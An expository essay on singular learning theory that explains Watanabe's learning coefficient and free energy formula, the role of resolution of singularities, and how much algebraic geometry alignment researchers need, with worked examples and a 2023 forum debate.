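# Whether algebraic geometry is necessary for productive work in singular learning theory

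## The question and the mathematics it concerns

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it with students and collaborators over about twenty years, and his 2009 book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* contains the main proofs. Since 2023, a group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has used the theory to study how structure forms inside neural networks during training.

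The proofs in singular learning theory rest on algebraic geometry, which few people in machine learning have studied. The experiments seem to draw mostly on one formula, and a reader who knows calculus and some probability can understand what it means. How much geometry someone needs to do good work in the field is therefore a practical question for anyone deciding what to learn first.

### Why neural networks are singular

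A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the weights. Here w denotes the full list of parameters and d the number of them. The loss of w on a data point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model with parameter w gives to that point, so a good parameter has a low loss. The training loss, Lₙ(w), is the average loss over the n samples collected. The population loss, L(w), is the average loss over the true distribution that produced those samples. Watanabe's theory describes the shape of L(w).

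The theory is Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters, multiplies it at each parameter w by the probability of the data given w, and rescales the result to sum to one. This gives the posterior. "Learning" here means how the posterior changes as more samples come in.

Textbook statistics usually assumes that different parameters of a model give different distributions, and that any small change in the parameter changes the distribution to first order. Statisticians call a model regular when both assumptions hold. With enough data, the posterior of a regular model is approximately Gaussian around the best parameter. A singular model violates at least one of the assumptions, so the theorem that justifies this approximation no longer applies.

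A single unit of a network shows the failure. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so with an input weight b and an output weight a it computes a · max(0, bx). For positive x, the output is 6x when a = 3 and b = 2, and also when a = 1 and b = 6. Multiplying the input weight by any positive number and dividing the output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so all positive a and b on the curve ab = 6 compute the same function.

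Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who trained as an algebraic geometer, considers this scaling symmetry uninteresting by itself. In a podcast interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he said that if every parameter had the same symmetry, nobody would have much reason to care. He is interested in how the freedom to change parameters without changing the function varies in amount and kind from place to place. The ReLU unit shows this variation when the function to learn is zero everywhere. Any parameters with a = 0 or b = 0 then fit the function, so the best parameters form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the parameters can move in one direction without changing the function. At the crossing they can move in either of two directions, but moving in both at once changes the function. Murfet calls all such freedom degeneracy,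 and he warned Filan that "symmetry" is only a first approximation to it.

### The learning coefficient

Watanabe measures degeneracy by volume. Let K(w) be the excess of the population loss over its minimum, so that K is zero exactly at the best parameters. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters, within some bounded region, that have K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) behaves like c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

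where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers know as the real log canonical threshold. The whole number m is the multiplicity. When m is 1 the logarithm drops out, and this is the version that Jesse Hoogland, who directs the research organisation Timaeus, gave to an AI safety audience: Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, described λ as the rate at which the volume of almost-as-good solutions scales with the tolerance.

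In the simplest case, K is a sum of d independent squares, w₁² + … + w_d². The parameters with K < ε fill a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the learning coefficient λ is d/2. Murfet's example for Filan has ten parameters, but only eight appear in the sum. The other two are free, and their range does not depend on ε, so the volume is proportional to ε⁴ and λ is 4. If all ten appeared, λ would be 5. More degenerate minima have lower learning coefficients, so the volume around them shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. Halving ε divides the volume by 16 with eight squares and by 32 with ten.

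In general, λ is not half the number of parameters that matter, although it is in these examples. With a single parameter and K = w⁴, the region K < ε is an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. There is only one best parameter, w = 0, and no free direction, but K is flatter there than w² is, so the volume of the region shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

The ReLU unit that has to learn the zero function illustrates the multiplicity m. With squared error and inputs spread symmetrically about zero, K is proportional to a²b². An elementary integral shows that the part of the unit square where a²b² < ε has area √ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At a point on one of the two lines away from the crossing, K behaves like a single square, so λ is still 1/2 but m = 1.

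That last comparison used a local version of the learning coefficient. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is computed only from parameters near a chosen minimum. Experimenters use the LLC, taking the weights that a training run has reached as the chosen point.

### The free energy formula

The free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the total probability that a Bayesian model gives to n samples, with the prior supplying the weights for the average over parameters. Lower is better. Watanabe proved that

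Fₙ = n · Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms,

where w₀ is a best parameter. For a regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1, which gives back the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool that penalises a model by half its number of parameters times log n. A singular model pays at most that much and often far less. As Liam Carroll, who wrote a master's thesis on the subject under Murfet, put it in an introductory series for alignment researchers, Carroll (2023), *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, the effective dimension of a singular model can fall below its parameter count and differ between regions of the parameter space.

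The same expansion applies to each region separately, and experimenters care about this regional version. The posterior puts most of its probability on the region with the lowest free energy, which depends on accuracy through a term in n and on complexity through a term in log n. Because n grows faster than log n, a more accurate region eventually has lower free energy than a less accurate one. At smaller n, the less accurate region can hold most of the probability because it is more degenerate.

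Suppose that, of Murfet's two minima, the one with ten squares has λ = 5 and a loss lower by 0.01, while the one with eight squares has λ = 4. At n = 100, the lower loss adds 1 to the first region's relative log posterior probability and the higher λ subtracts 4.6, so the simpler region is about 37 times as probable, ignoring the bounded terms. At n = 1,000, the two amounts are 10 and 6.9, and the more accurate region is about 22 times as probable. The two regions are equally probable near n = 650. Researchers call a sudden shift like this a phase transition. There is much less opportunity for one in regular models, where every parameter has the same λ.

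Ignoring the bounded terms is not always safe. They include the effect of the prior, which Murfet told Filan was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes his group used in experiments on a small toy network. An asymptotic formula is exact only in the limit, so researchers have had to check whether the predicted jumps appear at ordinary values of n.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, but engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights to reduce the loss. Nobody computes a posterior over the weights of a large network. Hoogland presents the Bayesian process as an idealised model of training whose predictions researchers then test on real networks. Murfet told Filan that moving from the Bayesian process to real training is "not a theoretically justified step". Algebraic geometry does not obviously help to justify it, because algebraic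 geometry describes the shape of K, and the missing justification concerns the path an optimiser takes across that shape.

### What algebraic geometry contributes

Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as a circle, the crossing lines ab = 0, or a curve that comes to a sharp point. Ordinary calculus works well for smooth shapes. Algebraic geometers have built tools for singularities, the places where smoothness fails, and Watanabe's theory depends above all on one tool, resolution of singularities. In 1964 Heisuke Hironaka proved that there is always a change of variables that turns a function such as K, near each point, into a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that is never zero. The basic step of a resolution is a blow-up. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to bring the theory into alignment research, writes on a slide that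 algebraic geometers faced with singularities "blow them up". For K = a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²). Since 1 + v² is never zero, K behaves like u² alone. Once K has this form, one can read the exponents λ and m from the powers and the factor by which the change of variables stretches volume. Watanabe's proof of the free energy formula uses this step.

For a sum of squares, a blow-up gives the same answer as calculating the volume of a ball, but takes more work. For a network with several layers, the set of best parameters can consist of surfaces that intersect in complicated ways, and the ball calculation then no longer applies.

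### How the theory reached alignment research

For most of its history, only Watanabe's circle and a few people elsewhere worked on the theory. Murfet told Filan that this changed after Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask him how the theory might apply to alignment. Murfet, who had been reading Watanabe with a few students in Melbourne, first replied that he did not think it was useful. He changed his mind after reading more of the alignment literature, and by the middle of 2023 he had sketched a research programme, which Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others then developed.

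The public starting point was a summit from 19 June to 1 July 2023. According to Lin's (2023) announcement, *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, the first week had tutorials on the foundations of the theory and the related statistical physics, streamed from the Topos Institute, and the second week had research talks. Carroll wrote his series to accompany the summit. Filan, who attended the lectures, recalled that at some point in 2023 the theory seemed to be all anyone was talking about.

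The programme, called developmental interpretability, uses quantities from singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a network during training. An experimenter estimates the LLC at many points in a training run and looks for changes that coincide with changes in what the network computes. In a later interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland distinguished this from a related line of work that holds the network fixed and asks how the geometry around it changes when the data change. Both require measurements of real networks, which have become large. The description of Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a joint interview with Hoogland and Murfet, mentions models of up to 7 billion parameters.

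### Two positions

On one view, a researcher who runs such experiments needs the free energy formula, a sense of what λ measures, and skill in machine learning, and can rely on textbooks for the rest. Carroll's series comes close to this view. He expects readers to know basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and tells them that "no prior knowledge of algebraic geometry is required". He means that none is required to follow his posts, which takes less than doing research, but the posts cover a fair part of what an experimenter uses, including the formula, the reason networks are singular, and worked phase transitions in small ReLU networks.

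Murfet gives a better argument for the same side. He told Filan that the LLC has "a sensible interpretation in terms of what's happening to the loss" when one perturbs the weights, and this interpretation does not depend on a proof that training resembles Bayesian learning. If estimates of the LLC keep matching structure that other methods can detect, he expects people to use it for that reason, while mathematicians continue trying to justify it.

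*Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025), a blog essay by a researcher formerly at the AI safety company Conjecture, calls the basic idea "super simple" and argues that similar conclusions may hold without exact singularities. Training stops early and uses noisy batches of data, so an optimiser cannot distinguish between parameters whose losses differ by less than the noise. These parameters form a region with volume whether or not the model is strictly singular. If this is right, much of the algebra describes a limit that real training never reaches.

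The essay's author had read Carroll's series but nothing by Watanabe, and asks readers to give the essay less weight for that reason. The essay describes Watanabe's criterion as replacing the number of parameters with a smaller number of "true parameters", those that remain after accounting for symmetries. Read literally, this works for sums of squares but fails for K = w⁴, where no symmetry removes a parameter but the penalty is still half that of a regular model. Somebody who knew the theory would have caught this small error in an informal note, but so would somebody who had only worked through the volume definition with calculus.

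The opposing view holds that the geometry is the substance of the theory and that people who skip it will only be able to repeat what others have shown to be safe. Watanabe wrote, in a line Carroll uses as an epigraph, that the knowledge to be discovered in a model "corresponds to a singularity". Murfet told Filan that before anyone had a practical way to estimate the learning coefficient, progress meant having one PhD student compute it for one model, and "you need some hardcore algebraic geometry to do that". His colleagues needed such exact values to test whether a sampling method that takes little compute gave correct estimates in large networks. They could run the test on deep linear networks, which multiply matrices with no nonlinearity between them, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already derived those networks' exact learning coefficients.

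The formula also holds only under certain conditions. Watanabe's first results assume realizability, meaning that some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, which would be surprising for a language model and human text. According to the reading list *Learn about SLT*, his 2018 book covers the non-realizable case but requires a further technical condition, "relatively finite variance". An experimenter who knows only the formula cannot tell whether this condition holds or what would change if it failed.

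### What "necessary" can mean

Murfet's statements fall on both sides of this question without contradiction because they concern different kinds of work. Using the theory includes running an estimator on a language model and interpreting the curve. Extending it includes proving that the formula holds under weaker assumptions, or deriving λ for a new architecture. Checking it includes noticing that an estimate is wrong, that a theorem does not cover the case at hand, or that an argument has confused two quantities. Algebraic geometry could be unnecessary for using the theory, necessary for much of the work of extending it, and sometimes necessary for checking it, since some errors can be found with a calculus exercise and others only with an exact value that a specialist had to derive.

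The question also depends on who has to know the geometry. To test their estimator against Aoyagi's theorem, Murfet's colleagues had to know that the theorem existed and read its statement correctly, but they did not have to be able to prove it. A citation is often enough for that, and a colleague can help further, so a team may depend on geometry that most of its members have never learned. The field is organised somewhat like this. Hoogland told Filan in 2024 that the research agenda was "split in two parts", with Murfet and his students on the theoretically heavy side and Timaeus training models and running sweeps of learning coefficients. The one mathematical task the experimenters cannot hand over is recognising when a result raises a question for the theorists.

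## Watanabe's proof of the free energy formula

Murfet told Filan that singular learning theory is "sort of made up of two pieces", and the proof of the free energy formula uses both. One is resolution of singularities, which is used to evaluate a certain kind of integral. The other is the theory of empirical processes, which deals with the randomness that comes from the integral's dependence on data. An empirical process is a random function of the parameters, whose value at each w depends on which samples were drawn. A fair amount of ordinary analysis connects the two pieces.

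### Separating the fixed part from the noise

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nLₙ(w)) over the prior φ(w). Let Kₙ(w) = Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w₀), the amount by which the training loss at w exceeds the training loss at a best parameter. Then

Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The first term is already the first term of the formula. What remains is to show that the integral shrinks like n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1).

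For a regular model this is a textbook calculation, which Carroll works through in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*. Near w₀ the loss is approximately quadratic, so the integrand is approximately Gaussian, and each of the d directions contributes a factor of n^(−1/2). The result has the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in a denominator. In a singular model that determinant is zero, so the calculation fails.

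Parameters far from the optimum can be handled without geometry. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes nKₙ(w) as nK(w) minus √n times a random function of w whose largest absolute value stays bounded in probability as n grows. Where K is at least some fixed ε, the exponent nKₙ is at least nε minus a multiple of √n. That region contributes an exponentially small amount, whereas the whole integral shrinks only like a power of n.

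The region near K = 0 is harder. Watanabe's later review, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), describes two obstacles there. The volume of the set K < ε is difficult to measure near a singularity, and the noise divided by √K becomes 0/0 on the set of best parameters. Resolution of singularities removes both obstacles.

### The change of variables

Hironaka's theorem provides a new space with coordinates u and a map w = g(u) back to the parameters. Near every point of the new space, one can choose the coordinates so that

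K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) · |g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, the factor by which g scales volume. The k's and h's are nonnegative integers, and b(u) is positive. One set of coordinates rarely covers the whole new space, so geometers use overlapping patches called charts. Finitely many charts are enough because Watanabe assumes the parameter set is closed and bounded.

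This is the step where algebraic geometry enters, and it enters as a citation. Watanabe applies Hironaka's theorem and does not prove it.

### From a pole to the log n term

The next object is the zeta function,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw.

The integral is finite for positive z. When z is negative, K(w)^z is infinite at the best parameters, and the integral diverges once z falls to −λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) likewise identifies the learning coefficient as the value of c below which K^(−c) has a finite integral near the chosen point. For K = w⁴, the integral of w^(−4c) near zero is finite exactly when c < 1/4, so the learning coefficient is 1/4, which agrees with the volume calculation.

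In the resolved coordinates the zeta function is easy to compute, because the integral splits into one-dimensional pieces such as

∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1).

The right-hand side makes sense even for values of z where the integral diverges, except at the pole z = −(h+1)/(2k), where it is infinite. The rest of the proof depends on the largest pole, −λ, so λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that share this smallest value. Since b(u) is positive, contributions from different charts cannot cancel.

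The next step uses analysis again. Let v(t) be the density of prior probability at K = t. Then ζ(z) is the integral of t^z v(t). This is the Mellin transform of v, which analysts know how to invert. A pole of order m at −λ corresponds to a leading term in v(t) proportional to t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1). Integrating v from 0 to ε gives the volume law. Integrating e^(−nt) v(t) gives n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), whose negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

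For the ReLU unit that has to learn the zero function, K = a²b² is already a product of powers, so we can work through the whole chain of steps directly. The zeta function over the unit square is 1/(2z+1)², which has a double pole at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Inverting the transform gives the same area as the elementary integral did.

*Expectations and the Exceptional Divisor* (Gerraty and Murfet, 2025) lists five steps for this half of the proof: write down the zeta function, resolve the singularities, find the largest pole, invert the Mellin transform, and take a Laplace transform. Only the second step is geometry, and the other four would be taught in a course on integral transforms.

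### Controlling the fluctuation

The argument so far has used K in place of Kₙ. To restore the noise, Watanabe has to divide it by something that vanishes at the same rate, which does not work in the original coordinates.

Linear regression with two weights shows why. Suppose y = ax₁ + bx₂ plus noise, and the true weights are both zero. To first order, one sample's contribution to the loss difference is −y(ax₁ + bx₂), while √K is proportional to √(a² + b²). Their ratio has no limit at the origin, because it is a multiple of yx₁ along the a axis and of yx₂ along the b axis. Under the blow-up a = u, b = uv, the sample's contribution becomes −yu(x₁ + vx₂). Dividing by u leaves −y(x₁ + vx₂), which has a definite value at u = 0 for every v. The blow-up replaces the origin with a line of points, one for each direction of approach. Linear regression doesn't require a blow-up, because the Gaussian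 approximation works there, but blow-ups work the same way at singularities where that approximation fails.

In general Watanabe writes u^k for the product of the u_j^(k_j), so that K = u^(2k), and shows that each sample's loss difference is u^k times a well-behaved function. This requires a condition called relatively finite variance: the average square of the loss difference must be at most a constant times K. It holds for regular models and whenever some parameter reproduces the truth, but it can fail when the truth lies outside a singular model. Given the condition,

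nKₙ(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u),

where ξₙ(u) is an empirical process with a definite value everywhere, including on K = 0. As n grows it converges to a Gaussian random function, uniformly over each chart. With t = n u^(2k), the exponent is t − √t · ξₙ(u), up to a sign on the last term, and n has disappeared from it. Every explicit power of n has moved out of the integral into the factor n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). What is left inside is a random quantity that settles to a limiting distribution, and its logarithm belongs to the bounded terms. Noise in the data can move the free energy up or down by a bounded amount, but it cannot alter the coefficient of log n.

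### The cusp, by resolution and by scaling

The curve x² = y³ has a cusp, or sharp point, at the origin. Let K = (x² − y³)², which is, up to a constant factor, the excess loss of a model that predicts x² − y³ with Gaussian noise when the right prediction is zero. Every point on the curve is then a best parameter. K expands to x⁴ − 2x²y³ + y⁶, which has no term of degree below four, so all its second derivatives are zero at the origin and a Gaussian approximation fails there. Near any other point on the curve, K is approximately proportional to the squared distance from the curve, so the local λ is 1/2.

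For the origin, put y = u² and x = u³v, with u positive. Then x² − y³ = u^6 (v² − 1), so

K = u^12 (v² − 1)², with Jacobian 2u⁴.

The coordinate u gives (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. The factor (v² − 1)² vanishes at v = ±1, which is the curve itself, and gives 1/2 as before. λ is the smaller value, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1. This substitution covers only positive y, but similar ones cover the remaining directions and give the same powers of u. *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius* (2013) uses the cusp as a worked example. Algebraic geometers usually find the cusp's value by a sequence of ordinary blow-ups, and they quote 5/6, the threshold of x² − y³ itself. Squaring the function halves the threshold, because K < ε means |x² − y³| < √ε.

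The small gap between 5/12 and 1/2 affects both the volumes and the posterior odds. Ignoring constants, at ε = 10^(−12) the volume is about 10^(−5) near the cusp and 10^(−6) near a smooth stretch of the curve. The posterior odds in favour of the cusp grow like n^(1/12), which is only about 3 at a million samples.

Scaling gives 5/12 much more quickly, without a resolution. Multiplying x by s³ and y by s² multiplies K by s^12 and area by s^5, so the region K < s^12 has s^5 times the area of the region K < 1. Setting ε = s^12 shows that the area of the region K < ε is proportional to ε^(5/12). *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026) treats the general case x^a + y^b, where a resolution gives the exponent 1/a + 1/b, in agreement with scaling.

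### Where the shortcut stops working

The scaling argument relies on an unstated assumption that the region K < 1 has finite area. This holds for the cusp, where the region extends to infinity along the curve but each branch is only about y^(−3/2) wide at height y. It fails for K = (x² − y²)², whose best parameters form two crossing lines, because the widths shrink only like 1/y and the area grows logarithmically. Scaling still gives the correct λ, 1/2, but it misses the multiplicity, which is 2.

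It can also get λ wrong. Watanabe gives an example with three parameters that comes from a small neural network:

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴.

Watanabe resolves the singularity with four charts and finds λ = 3/4. A simpler scaling argument suggests λ = 1. Multiplying a and b by s and c by s² multiplies the first term by s⁴, the second by s⁶, and volume by s⁴, so the second term looks negligible near the origin. The scaling argument fails because the first term vanishes on the whole surface c = −ab, where only the second term remains.

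Using c′ = ab + c as a coordinate in place of c fixes the calculation and leaves volume unchanged. K becomes c′² + a²b⁴, whose two terms have no variables in common, so their learning coefficients add. The first contributes 1/2 and the second 1/4, the smaller of its two ratios. Calculus therefore does give 3/4 if one finds the right coordinate, but the wrong calculation looks just as tidy unless one checks whether the rescaled region has finite volume.

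Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist, and Watanabe notes that an algorithm finds them in finitely many blow-ups. However, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) calls explicit resolution "notoriously difficult and generally impractical", and its own exact method is for models with two parameters. Nobody resolves K for networks of realistic size, so although the theorem guarantees that λ exists, its numerical value has to come from a special derivation or an estimate.

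### Jet schemes

Murfet told Filan in 2024 that resolution of singularities is "kind of hardcore" and that it is hard to extract intuition from it. He, the geometer Simon Lehalleur and the doctoral student Zhongtian Chen were looking at an alternative based on jet schemes, which he described as having a more dynamical flavour.

A jet is a short piece of a path, written as a polynomial in time. For the cusp, x(t) and y(t) have terms up to t⁵, and x(t)² − y(t)³ must have no terms up to t⁵, so that the path stays on the curve to that accuracy. Paths through the smooth points form a six-dimensional family. If x(t) starts at t³ and y(t) starts at t², the path passes through the cusp, and x² and y³ both start at t⁶, so the condition holds whatever the coefficients are. Three coefficients of x and four of y are then free, so these paths form a seven-dimensional family.

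*Singularities of Pairs via Jet Schemes* contains a formula that turns such counts into a threshold. The threshold is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the largest ratio, over all orders m, of the dimension of the jets to m + 1. Here m is the order of the jet, not the multiplicity. For the cusp the threshold is 2 − 7/6 = 5/6, and half of that is 5/12. The starting powers 3 and 2 are the exponents from the substitution above, but they now describe how fast a path can leave the cusp in each direction while staying nearly on the curve. Murfet hoped this picture would help with the question of how stable the structures in a model are when the data distribution shifts.

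Using the jet formula with a threshold that was looked up rather than derived can give the wrong value, because most of the literature is about complex polynomials, whose thresholds never exceed 1, as *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius* notes. As a real function, a² + b² + c² has λ = 3/2. Its complex threshold is 1, because the equation a² + b² + c² = 0 has a surface of solutions over the complex numbers. The theory of real thresholds is much less developed. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, recast the computation of λ as a problem in computer algebra and remarked that the real thresholds it needs were not well investigated. Sixteen years later, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* still describes the literature on them as sparse.

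### What resolution supplies

In the examples above with a known answer, λ could have been found with calculus, but calculus does not show that λ always exists. The function exp(−1/w²), set to 0 at w = 0, has derivatives of every order, yet the interval on which it is below ε has length 2/√(log 1/ε), which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε. A model with that K has no positive learning coefficient, and its free energy has no λ log n term. For K = |w|^π the exponent exists but is 1/π, which is irrational. Watanabe's theorem excludes both cases by requiring K to be analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. For analytic K, resolution shows that the volume follows a power law, possibly with logarithmic factors, and that the exponent is rational. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) states the corresponding fact about the zeta function,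 that all its poles are real, negative and rational.

Joseph Bernstein showed in 1972 that the zeta function can be extended past its first pole using differential operators instead of resolution. But Watanabe's proof also has to control the noise at every best parameter at once, including the singular ones, and for that he needs coordinates in which the loss difference is divisible by u^k. A scaling argument can give the right λ for K without proving that the same λ appears in the free energy of real data.

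### What taking the theorem on trust costs

Even specialists cite the theorem when they only need its conclusion. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) prove a bound on the Solomonoff distribution, which gives a string of bits more probability the more short programs produce it. λ log n appears in the bound. They list Watanabe's hypotheses in full in an appendix and cite his result. Their own work is mainly to approximate the integral by sums that a single program can generate, and their argument uses no blow-ups. A reader who takes the theorem on trust can still understand what λ means, since the volume law defines it without resolution of singularities.

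Such a reader is less able to see why each hypothesis is needed. For example, the prior usually affects only the bounded terms, so the reader could easily conclude that it never affects λ. But in the proof the prior multiplies the Jacobian in the factor that determines the h's, so a prior that vanishes at the best parameters changes λ. Watanabe points out that Jeffreys' prior, a common default in statistics, does vanish at singularities and makes λ at least d/2. For a model that predicts w² with Gaussian noise when the truth is zero, a flat prior gives λ = 1/4. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to |w| here, so h = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

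Analyticity is another case. For the ReLU unit, K = a²b² is a polynomial, but Watanabe's condition applies to the loss on individual samples, which has a kink at b = 0, so the theorem as stated does not cover the unit. Cutting the parameter space along b = 0 and treating the two halves separately repairs the argument, because the loss on each half is a polynomial in a and b. No such simple cut is available for a deep ReLU network, which has very many kinks whose positions depend on the input. Carroll thinks the results probably extend to non-analytic settings under suitable conditions. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) raises a related complaint, that users of Watanabe's theory often have to verify technical conditions after the change of variables, and develops a framework that applies at finite n.

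An experimenter can also use the proof to see which variations of a method are safe. Raising the likelihood to a power β below 1 softens the posterior, and Murfet told Filan that people ask whether they may change β when they estimate the LLC. He said they may, but that fewer people can look at the theory and know that. The parameter β appears in the proof but not in the free energy formula. Watanabe repeats the substitution with β proportional to 1/log n and finds that the posterior average of nKₙ is λ/β plus noise that grows only like √(log n), whereas at β = 1 the noise is as large as λ.

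The resolved space contains more information than λ and m. Geometers call the set of points that g sends to K = 0 the exceptional divisor. For the cusp, it includes the line u = 0, which gave 5/12. Gerraty and Murfet argue that posterior averages of other quantities, such as correlations between a network's outputs on two inputs, depend on integrals over pieces of this set. For a toy linear network, they predicted that one such correlation, before dividing by the total probability of the data, would decay like n^(−5/2), except at particular angles between the inputs where the leading integral cancels. In their plots, the power law breaks down at those angles. They worked with K rather than Kₙ, and list the effect of the noise ξₙ(u) on these averages as an open problem.

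## A 2023 dispute over whether calculus is enough

On 18 June 2023, the day before the summit on singular learning theory and alignment opened, Ege Erdil posted *My impression of singular learning theory* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Erdil, a former researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, said he was no expert. He thought a general audience could follow the theory without hearing about blow-ups, and he asked experts what his version left out. LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* index shows 30 comments under his post. Much of the thread discusses how much of the theory remains without the geometry.

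### The theory as a counting argument

Erdil starts from a network whose weights can take only finitely many values, as they do on a computer. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function. He defines a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of the fraction of settings that compute it. If 1,000 settings out of a million compute one function and only 10 compute another, the second is more complex by log 100, or about 4.6.

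He then assumes that noisy gradient descent, run long enough, visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−βL), where L is the loss and the constant β depends on the learning rate. The probability of ending at a given function is therefore proportional to e^(−βL) times the fraction of settings that compute it. If the two functions in the example have equal loss, the one with 1,000 settings is 100 times as likely as the other. The argument does not require the loss to be smooth.

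One commenter liked the presentation and pointed out that it nearly reproduces the volume definition of λ, adding that "you don't need any mathematics beyond calculus to write that down". The commenter said that only computing the value requires resolution of singularities.

The claim about the definition is right. λ is the limit of log V(ε) / log ε as ε goes to zero, which anyone familiar with limits and volumes can understand. The claim about resolution slightly understates its role, since Watanabe also used resolution to prove that the limit exists and that noise in the data doesn't change it.

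The same commenter doubted that anyone could work with Erdil's count, because it depends on how the computer stores numbers. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are concentrated near zero. There are as many between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1, and so on down to extremely small values, so about 92% of the positive ones below 1 are smaller than 0.001. A literal count would therefore favour functions that use tiny weights, purely because of the number format. Later in the thread Erdil avoided this problem by counting points on an evenly spaced grid instead, but as the grid gets finer, counting points again amounts to measuring volume.

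Another commenter objected that the post described nothing specific to singular learning theory. The commenter said the idea that many parameters compute the same function, with a bias towards simple functions, went back to the 1990s, "no algebraic geometry required". In the commenter's view, Watanabe's theory added the claim that as n grows, parameters near singular points come to dominate the average, because volume clusters there. Erdil could not see what this added to his own account.

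### Two crossing lines

A commenter tried to settle the matter with an example. A network with two weights a and b multiplies its input by ab, and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is K = a²b², as it was for the ReLU unit, so the best parameters again form two crossing lines. They all compute the same function, so Erdil's complexity is the same for all of them. The commenter wrote that, according to singular learning theory, gradient descent is more likely to end up at the origin, where the lines cross.

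Erdil answered that his account also favours the origin. The origin is the only point on the lines where the Hessian vanishes, so it has a "much higher" effective dimension and many more nearly optimal parameters around it.

Neither of them computed λ. As with the ReLU unit, only the multiplicity differs between the origin and a point such as (0, 1), so the preference for the origin is real but only logarithmic. To see how weak that is, take the unit square and a small number η, and look at the region where ab < η, which is the same as K < η². Where a is below η, b can take any value up to 1. For larger a, b can go up to η/a. The area is therefore

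η + ∫ η/a da (from η to 1) = η(1 + ln 1/η).

The same integral over a corner square of side s is η(1 + ln(s²/η)) if s² is larger than η. Dividing this by the full integral gives the corner's share of the nearly optimal parameters.

| η | Share in the corner square of side 0.1 | Share in the corner square of side √η |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−3) | 42% | 13% |
| 10^(−6) | 69% | 7% |
| 10^(−12) | 84% | 3% |

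The square of side 0.1 covers 1% of the area, so even 42% is a strong concentration. But the square's share grows very slowly as η shrinks, and does not reach 99% until η is about 10^(−200). After n samples the posterior sits mostly where K is of order 1/n, so η = 10^(−3) corresponds to about a million samples and η = 10^(−6) to about a trillion.

Comparing the corner square with one of the same size beside (0, 1) shows the logarithm more directly. The corner square contains about 97 times as much of the region as the other square at η = 10^(−6), and about 228 times as much at 10^(−12). If the two learning coefficients had differed by only 1/4, the same decrease in η would have multiplied this ratio by 1,000.

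Erdil attempted a calculation in which he rounded every function to the nearest multiple of η, placed the weights on a grid with spacing ε (not a tolerance here), and counted the grid points whose function rounds to zero. A disc of radius about √η around the origin contains on the order of η/ε² of these points. Further out, at k grid steps along one of the lines, he correctly found about η/(kε²). He summed these counts to get √η/ε for everything outside the disc, and concluded that the disc contains almost all of the points when η/ε² goes to zero.

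The sum is wrong because adding 1/k over a range gives a logarithm. The total outside the disc is therefore about η/ε² times ln(1/η), which is larger than the count inside. Adding 1/k² instead would give his figure of √η/ε. The limit is also backwards, even on his own figures. When η/ε² goes to zero, the disc becomes narrower than one grid step and contains a single grid point, while the lines contain about 1/ε each. In the opposite limit, where the grid is fine, his disc contains about 10% of the points at η = 10^(−6), and its share falls as η shrinks.

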